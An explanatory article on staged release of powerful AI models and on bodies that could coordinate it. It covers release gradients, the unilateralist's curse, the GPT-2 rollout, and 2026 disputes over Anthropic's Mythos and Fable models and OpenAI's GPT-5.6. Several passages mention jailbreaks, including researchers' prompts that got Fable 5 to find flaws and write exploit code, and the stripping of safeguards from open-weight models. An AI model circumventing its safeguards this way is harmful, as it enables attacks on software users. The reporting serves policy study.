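# Multi-stakeholder bodies for coordinating the staged release of powerful AI systems

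## What is a staged release, and what would a body that coordinates one do?

A staged release makes an AI model available in steps, with a decision before each step about whether to continue. The company or group that trains the model (the developer) usually makes that decision alone. Staging matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because some of their abilities are dangerous and people outside the developer need time to prepare. Several proposals would therefore create a coordinating body, independent of any one developer, to judge how dangerous a model is, set release dates for the whole industry, or discourage developers from releasing models early.

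An AI model that is very good at finding software flaws could help a bank fix its own systems, but it could also help a criminal exploit the same flaws. Mozilla used one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out a simulated network break-in from start to finish. The developer of such a model has to choose who gets it, and when.

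Releasing an AI model to everybody on the same day gives attackers and defenders equal access, but defenders have more work to do. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), an attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and strike. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait while users install it. In the paper's game-theoretic model, a simultaneous release speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has the shorter path. Withholding the AI model from everybody leaves both sides with the tools they already have. Defenders gain a lead only if they get the AI model first.

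How long defenders' lead lasts depends on what else attackers can get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds the possibility that attackers steal the model, imitate it or use a foreign one. Early access then gives defenders an exclusive head start only if their protection is in place before the general release and before attackers find a substitute. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer. Staged release is meant to lengthen this buffer, or at least to use it well.

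### What a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer's staff use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The developer can stop using it at any time and worries mainly about theft of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour.

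The next stage is vetted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and a set of approved organisations, called an early-access group, sends requests to it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a small group of this kind because the developer can then update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. However, Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully see whether approved users are sharing their logins or screens with somebody else.

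With a public interface, anyone can sign up. Safeguards block dangerous requests, and the developer can log what users do, limit their usage and close their accounts. It can also withdraw the model, but this does not undo the effects of earlier access. Attackers will still know about any flaws they found, and a competitor may already have trained an imitation on the model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation.

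Open weights are another matter. Here the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". Users can strip out the safeguards by training the model a little further, at small cost. Licence terms do not help much: Meta's licence prohibited military use, and its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects anyway. (A fully open release goes further still and includes the training data and code.)

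As a compromise, some developers have let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman judged this unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Hosted access comes before open weights in a staged release because a developer that opens a hosted model to the public too soon can withdraw it once it notices the damage. Damage from publishing weights too soon has no such end point. Commey's calculations reflect this difference by adding a one-off loss for open weights to the ongoing losses from misuse. They also include the drawbacks of restriction, since hosted access can expose users' queries to the developer and shut out people who cannot pay or do not qualify.

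### Size, user group, capability

Developers have staged releases in three ways. One is by model size. In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the rule behind this approach as releasing a larger model only if nobody has misused the smaller one in a meaningful way. The rule works to the extent that the smaller model is representative of the larger one. If a dangerous ability appears only at full size, a few months without misuse of the smaller version provide little evidence that the larger one is safe.

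Staging by user group means releasing the whole model to a limited group of people, then gradually allowing more people to use it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of granting access to outside auditors and expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, before the general public. Most of the 2026 debate is about this kind of staging. Someone has to decide who gets early access, which is worth a lot of money.

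A developer can also stage a release by capability, giving everyone the model but not everything it can do. OpenAI at first let outsiders only send queries to GPT-3. A developer can add other functions later, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data. If a model has hacking skills, the public version might refuse to write attack code while vetted security teams use a version that does not refuse, though this arrangement is only as reliable as the refusals. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by giving a small group full access while a large group has partial access.

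Under all of these arrangements, the developer decides how to release its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about earlier research on release and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead. A coordinating body would also move the decision outside the developer, though not necessarily to a regulator.

### Three functions

Such a body would first judge risk claims, which are statements, with evidence, that a model is or is not dangerous enough to justify restricting it. Developers may understate the danger to sell a product or overstate it to get publicity.

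The body would also set schedules that specify who gets access at each step, how long the step lasts and what has to happen before the next. It would deter unilateral release, in which one developer releases a system before or outside a schedule that the others are following.

A hypothetical case shows how the functions depend on one another. A developer named Alder finishes a model and submits a claim that the model can break into most office networks and that its release should therefore wait. The body's testers repeat Alder's experiments on networks Alder has never seen. The model gets into 14 of 20, and two testers bypass its safeguards with prompts within a day. The body accepts the claim and sets a schedule for every developer's models at this level. Eighty organisations that write or run widely used software get access for ten weeks before the public gets a version that refuses to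 attack networks, and publishing any model's weights requires a separate review. In week six a rival, Birch, reaches the same level and announces a launch for the following Monday. Birch has signed the body's agreement, so it waits rather than face a fine and lose its own early access to other members' models. If Birch had not signed, the body could have done little except complain in public, and the eighty organisations would have lost four weeks they were counting on.

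The main precedent is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. A third party often passes the report to the maker and negotiates the publication date. The usual wait before publication became 90 days.

### Institutions that look similar

Many companies already have people whose job is to raise objections. Schuett and colleagues describe ethics boards that advise a company's directors, review releases and in some designs could delay or veto them. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The record elsewhere is poor. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some members. Nine of the eleven people on the ethics board of Axon,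 which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced Taser-carrying drones for schools without consulting them first. An ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. Even a strong board would be of limited use in the example above, because the problem there was a rival, Birch, and a company's board has no say over what its rivals release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that began in July 2023, brings rival companies together. Its *Membership* page listed six firms in mid-2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. Under a March 2025 agreement, members tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards); threats,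 such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons.

Sharing information this way is useful and apparently works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures, and that the forum wants to try sharing with companies outside it, though this is the forum's own account of its work. The forum has also produced a common method for rating how serious a bypass of a model's cyber safeguards is, which comes fairly close to judging a risk claim. But it has no mandate to set release dates. A firm that wants to join must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a launch, but the firm keeps control of those reviews. A member that learns through the forum that a rival's model has a dangerous capability can still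 release its own model immediately.

A government licensing agency is at the other extreme. The think tank Third Way proposes one in *Check Before Launch*, which would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, decide whether each model is safe to release. Such an agency could legally block a release, which a voluntary body cannot do. But a licence determines whether one applicant may release one model. It does not by itself determine who should have access to the model before then, or coordinate release dates between companies. A legislature could give the agency those tasks too, which would make it a coordinating body with legal powers. Because the types overlap, what a body may decide, and for whom, is a better guide to its role than its name.

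A self-regulatory organisation falls between the club and the agency. It is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. The standard American example is FINRA, which regulates securities brokers under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have modelled the planned body on FINRA and hope to open it by early 2027. It would start without government oversight, and its enforcement powers were still undefined in September 2026. Until those powers are settled, it is hard to say whether it will be a coordinating body or a second forum.

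### Who would sit on it

"Multi-stakeholder" means that the members come from several groups with something to gain or lose, not only the developers. Özcan and colleagues sort the parties to open-weight releases into those who build and fund models, those who evaluate them and set standards, and those who put rules into force, chiefly governments. That list leaves out the software makers and infrastructure operators who would have to do the patching during a staged release.

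Developers want to sell their AI systems. In Commey's model, a private developer weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears itself, so it tends to favour shorter delays than the public would. A developer that must wait wants its rivals to wait too, and it wants its trade secrets protected while outsiders examine its system. Developers of open-weight systems also fear that a body run by their closed competitors will define danger so that open-weight systems always count as dangerous.

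Software makers want early access to the model and enough time to act on what it finds. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, called in June for closer cooperation with governments and independent security experts. Operators of networks, power grids and banks want much the same, plus a fair chance of being on the list for early access. In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, Garg, Chernow and colleagues, all of the telecoms company Comcast, argue that no developer can see the full range of equipment that different industries run, so a list drawn up privately will leave whole sectors exposed. Companies left off the list can only guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections. Garg and colleagues ask for published criteria that favour organisations whose failure would endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Comcast would benefit from such criteria,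 but that does not undermine the argument about blind spots.

Governments want warning of threats and protection for public services. They may also want to break into other people's networks, which they can't do through a flaw that everyone has patched. Independent evaluators want deep enough access to test claims properly and the freedom to report what they find. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that decisions to deploy dangerous models should not rest on a developer's judgement alone, and that this may require building up a field of such evaluators. Academic researchers, small firms and civil-society groups worry about the concentration of power. Solaiman emphasises that restricting access leaves a few rich organisations deciding who may use the technology, and that a temporary restriction can become permanent.

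One company can have several of these interests. Google trains frontier models and also makes the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, which billions of people use. It would ask for a short delay on its own model as a developer, and a long delay on everyone else's as a software maker.

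## Why is one developer's restraint not enough?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the public only until somebody else releases a similar one. Commercial pressure makes that more likely, but the problem would exist even if every developer cared only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take a step that affects everybody. Each member honestly estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too high. Because any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

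One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The idea adapts the "winner's curse" from auction theory. The highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the price was too high.

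### The arithmetic

Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that N developers are able to release it. Each developer's estimate equals the true value of the release plus a random error. Let p be the probability that the error is large enough to make this harmful release look beneficial. A single developer then holds back with probability 1 − p. The model stays private only if all N developers hold back, and if their errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one developer releases is therefore:

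P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.1, each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten. With one developer, the chance of a harmful release is 10%. With five it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The chance rises because there are more opportunities for somebody to make a mistake, even though no developer has become more reckless. The least careful developer also affects this risk far more than the average one. If one of the five has a p of 0.5 and the other four stay at 0.1, the chance rises from 41% to 67%.

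The value of p depends on how bad the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are normally distributed. If a release's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each developer has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea, and with four developers the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. At two standard deviations below zero, that chance falls to about 9%. The curse is therefore worst for mildly harmful releases, where honest people are most likely to disagree.

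All of these figures assume that developers' errors are independent. In practice, developers read the same research and often run the same tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. With partial correlation, the chance would be somewhere in between. For example, it would be about 38% if ten developers shared a single judgement half of the time and judged independently the other half.

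When developers' errors are correlated, one developer is less likely to err alone, but a vote is also less likely to catch the errors. If five developers judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, so a vote would stop nearly every harmful release. If all five rely on the same faulty test, a vote is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than asking one of them.

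### Ways to lift the curse

Developers could try to solve this problem by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this can fail when developers don't know who else has a similar model, when the information is dangerous to share, or when people still disagree after seeing all of it.

A developer that cannot talk to the others can still set a higher threshold for releasing a system. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because winning is a sign that they overestimated it. Similarly, a developer should ask how good a release would look if everyone else able to make it had decided against it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer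 should release whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation for a real decision.

The remaining option is for each developer to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the unilateralist's curse, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. A majority vote is better because it follows the middle estimate and so protects against one person's bad judgement. American microbiologists set a precedent in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.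 National laws can also stop developers within a country from acting alone, but the most permissive country may then decide for everybody else.

It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to release a model can vote, the result will be biased towards release, because anyone who decided early on that such a model was a bad idea never built one. The people who would live with the consequences also have a claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding any member that intends to release whatever the result, partly to give such members a reason to comply.

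A badly designed vote can also block good releases. Suppose a release would do good, each of five members independently has a 90% chance of recognising this, and any one of them can veto it. All five would approve only 59% of such releases, and the group would block the rest. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that all the others support.

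Even a well-designed vote can suppress something valuable. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Much scientific and political progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to the paper, argues similarly that acting alone usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They add that if earlier societies were too deferential, the curse may have done some good by pushing the other way. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that deference helps only in a field that is not already too cautious, and we cannot use the formula to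 determine whether AI is such a field.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The best-documented test of one developer's restraint is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so if it withheld the full version, and that the field would have time to discuss what to do.

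OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by people at OpenAI, gives the fullest account.

Four research institutions worked with OpenAI on the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. The standard contract barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could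 block publication only on safety grounds. These agreements took a lot of negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that vetting each partner once and then giving it access to several models might be better, though they note that every extra partner makes a leak more likely.

The partners' findings were mixed. In Cornell's survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. But Middlebury's researchers trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced usable propaganda for each ideology.

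OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anybody had carried them out. Solaiman and colleagues think that press coverage of the February announcement prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The monitoring is decent evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not make their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by such groups.

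### The replications

Several organisations followed OpenAI's example, though nothing obliged them to. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model called Grover and at first held back the larger versions. Hugging Face, a language-technology company, also decided against releasing a large model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model.

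Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he describes spending about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, with Google providing the main computing power for free. In June he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Three OpenAI researchers talked to Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, changed it. The argument that persuaded Leahy had little to do with GPT-2 itself. It was that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post with long extracts from his essays, praises this as a way to avoid the unilateralist's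 curse. Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments for release, so he was deferring much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

Leahy gave up little through his restraint. His *Addendum* reports that his replica was far weaker than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, it scored 109 against GPT-2's 8.6, and lower is better. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published, and a commenter on the forum post called his gesture purely symbolic. However, he thought somebody could use the replica as a shortcut to a stronger model.

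In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model of their own. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code that Grover's developers had published, and their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tried. OpenAI had by then withheld its own model of this size for about six months, and it released that model three months later.

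Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two beginners could replicate GPT-2, many other people could too, so withholding it achieved little, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text. This argument is sensible for any one group, but if developers become more willing to publish because they expect somebody else to do it anyway, p in the formula rises with N. In the example with five developers, increasing p from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a release from 41% to 67%.

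The students' work also had lasting benefits. In 2023, people were still downloading the students' collection of web text almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). But the students could have published the text without the model.

Whether the groups talked to each other depended partly on luck. OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately after he announced his plan. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with technical questions, without success. OpenAI said in August that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation, and that these conversations meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems.

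Solaiman and colleagues say that before the February announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or when other labs would publish similar models. Afterwards, it mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had progressed. The paper recommends that AI organisations build communication channels with each other and experiment with ways of using them, because the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what the others do. These channels would make it easier to share evidence before a release, but every lab would still be free to publish, so later proposals add some form of shared review.

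### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers did not believe OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an appeal for the full model and then a rebuttal, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had called the delay a smart precaution and others had dismissed it as a stunt.

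The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a more useful criticism. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. This criticism holds whatever OpenAI's motives were. In February 2019 OpenAI made the risk claim, held most of the evidence for it and benefited from the attention. Outsiders without the full model had no good way to tell whether the claim was an honest warning or an advertisement.

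An honest warning can also come too early. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, revisited the decision in an essay five years later. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

### How far the case carries

GPT-2 shows how the decision passes to whoever is least worried. But the unilateralist's curse applies only to releases that do more harm than good, and nobody has shown that publishing GPT-2 did. If publication was harmless or useful, OpenAI was too cautious and the Brown students corrected its mistake. We also can't estimate p from one case, especially when the groups involved read each other's papers, reused each other's code and in some cases talked directly.

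GPT-2 was also very weak by present standards. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects. By May 2024, training the smallest version from scratch took 90 minutes and cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The lack of visible misuse in 2019 is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen with a model that can break into computer networks.

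Replication also costs far more now. Two students with $50,000 of donated computing could match the full GPT-2 within six months, whereas few organisations can attempt to train a frontier model. N is therefore small at first, so one developer's restraint may gain more time than it did in 2019. But even with three developers and p = 0.1, the chance that at least one makes a harmful release is 27%, and it rises whenever another developer catches up.

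## Who decided how the most capable models of 2026 were released?

Between April and August 2026, control over the release of the most capable AI models shifted from their developers towards the US government, although Congress passed no law about it. In April, Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the government had forced two newer Anthropic models offline and was vetting the first users of OpenAI's next model. No independent body made any of these decisions.

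### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to an early-access group instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve founding members: Anthropic itself, three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement did not name them.

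Members were to use the model for defence, such as looking for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, or staging mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The published terms are looser than those in OpenAI's GPT-2 contracts, which required a report every four weeks.

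Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some of them might not care about safety, so defenders needed to start early. A general release would have to wait until safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs, and Anthropic planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model first. Willison called this a reasonable trade-off in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, although he was not among the trusted partners.

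On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which were mostly absent from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Anthropic said it chose these partners because a successful attack on any one's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

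That figure favours companies whose software is used worldwide. No EU member state has 100 million inhabitants, so an attack on one country's hospitals or power grid would fall short of it unless the damage spread to other countries. Anthropic did not apply the figure to every partner, but it made the estimates itself. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, and the 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of that total.

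### Europe's wait

heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the first partners were mainly American and included government agencies and several banks. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test Mythos, but the EU's institutions could not. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day.

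Anthropic then declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to its own new model.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described the agency as the first EU body to get one. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU had to set up a secure way of using the model before ENISA could have access. The two sides also had to agree on how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European bodies used the model, according to heise online's account of a Financial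 Times report. ENISA began testing only in September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that the agency still lacked the latest version.

Anthropic's choice of partners therefore explains the first two months of ENISA's wait, and the negotiations explain at least part of the other three. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Three months of negotiation took up a quarter to a half of that time.

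### One model, two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the release was staged by capability as well as by user group. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable and its responses. If a request looks dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

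A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone. It was able to release Fable by accepting less precise safeguards, with classifiers that blocked a lot of legitimate security work along with the dangerous requests. Anthropic itself made the decision to launch, after the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

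Anthropic has kept to this pattern. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Version 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of those for Mythos Preview. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving into this scheme. Organisations no longer have to wait for an invitation, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

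### The government's voluntary scheme

The government began by asking for information. On 5 May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards removed. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024 and since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to stop a release.

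President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would slow American companies, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. It also directs officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

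Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government would get the model 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". News reports generally described this as 30 days before public release, but the public would get the model last, after the early-access group. Officials would also help choose that group, a choice Anthropic had made for itself in April. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

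The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

### Nineteen days offline

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using the models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

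Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could do it. If so, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department,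 which had imposed the controls.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

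Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 for the rest of Glasswing's partners, including the foreign ones. Anthropic had drawn up the original list of partners, but it now needed the government's cooperation to serve them.

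### GPT-5.6 and the private rulebook

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

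The GPT-5.6 preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It also said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

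The framework that the June order called for was ready by early August. On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling".

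Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. The model stays in a secure environment during the review, and apparently even the developer's own staff have limited access.

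Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound Alibaba or DeepSeek. American companies that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models.

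The framework's text was still private in October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question presumably matters to ENISA and Britain's AI Security Institute.

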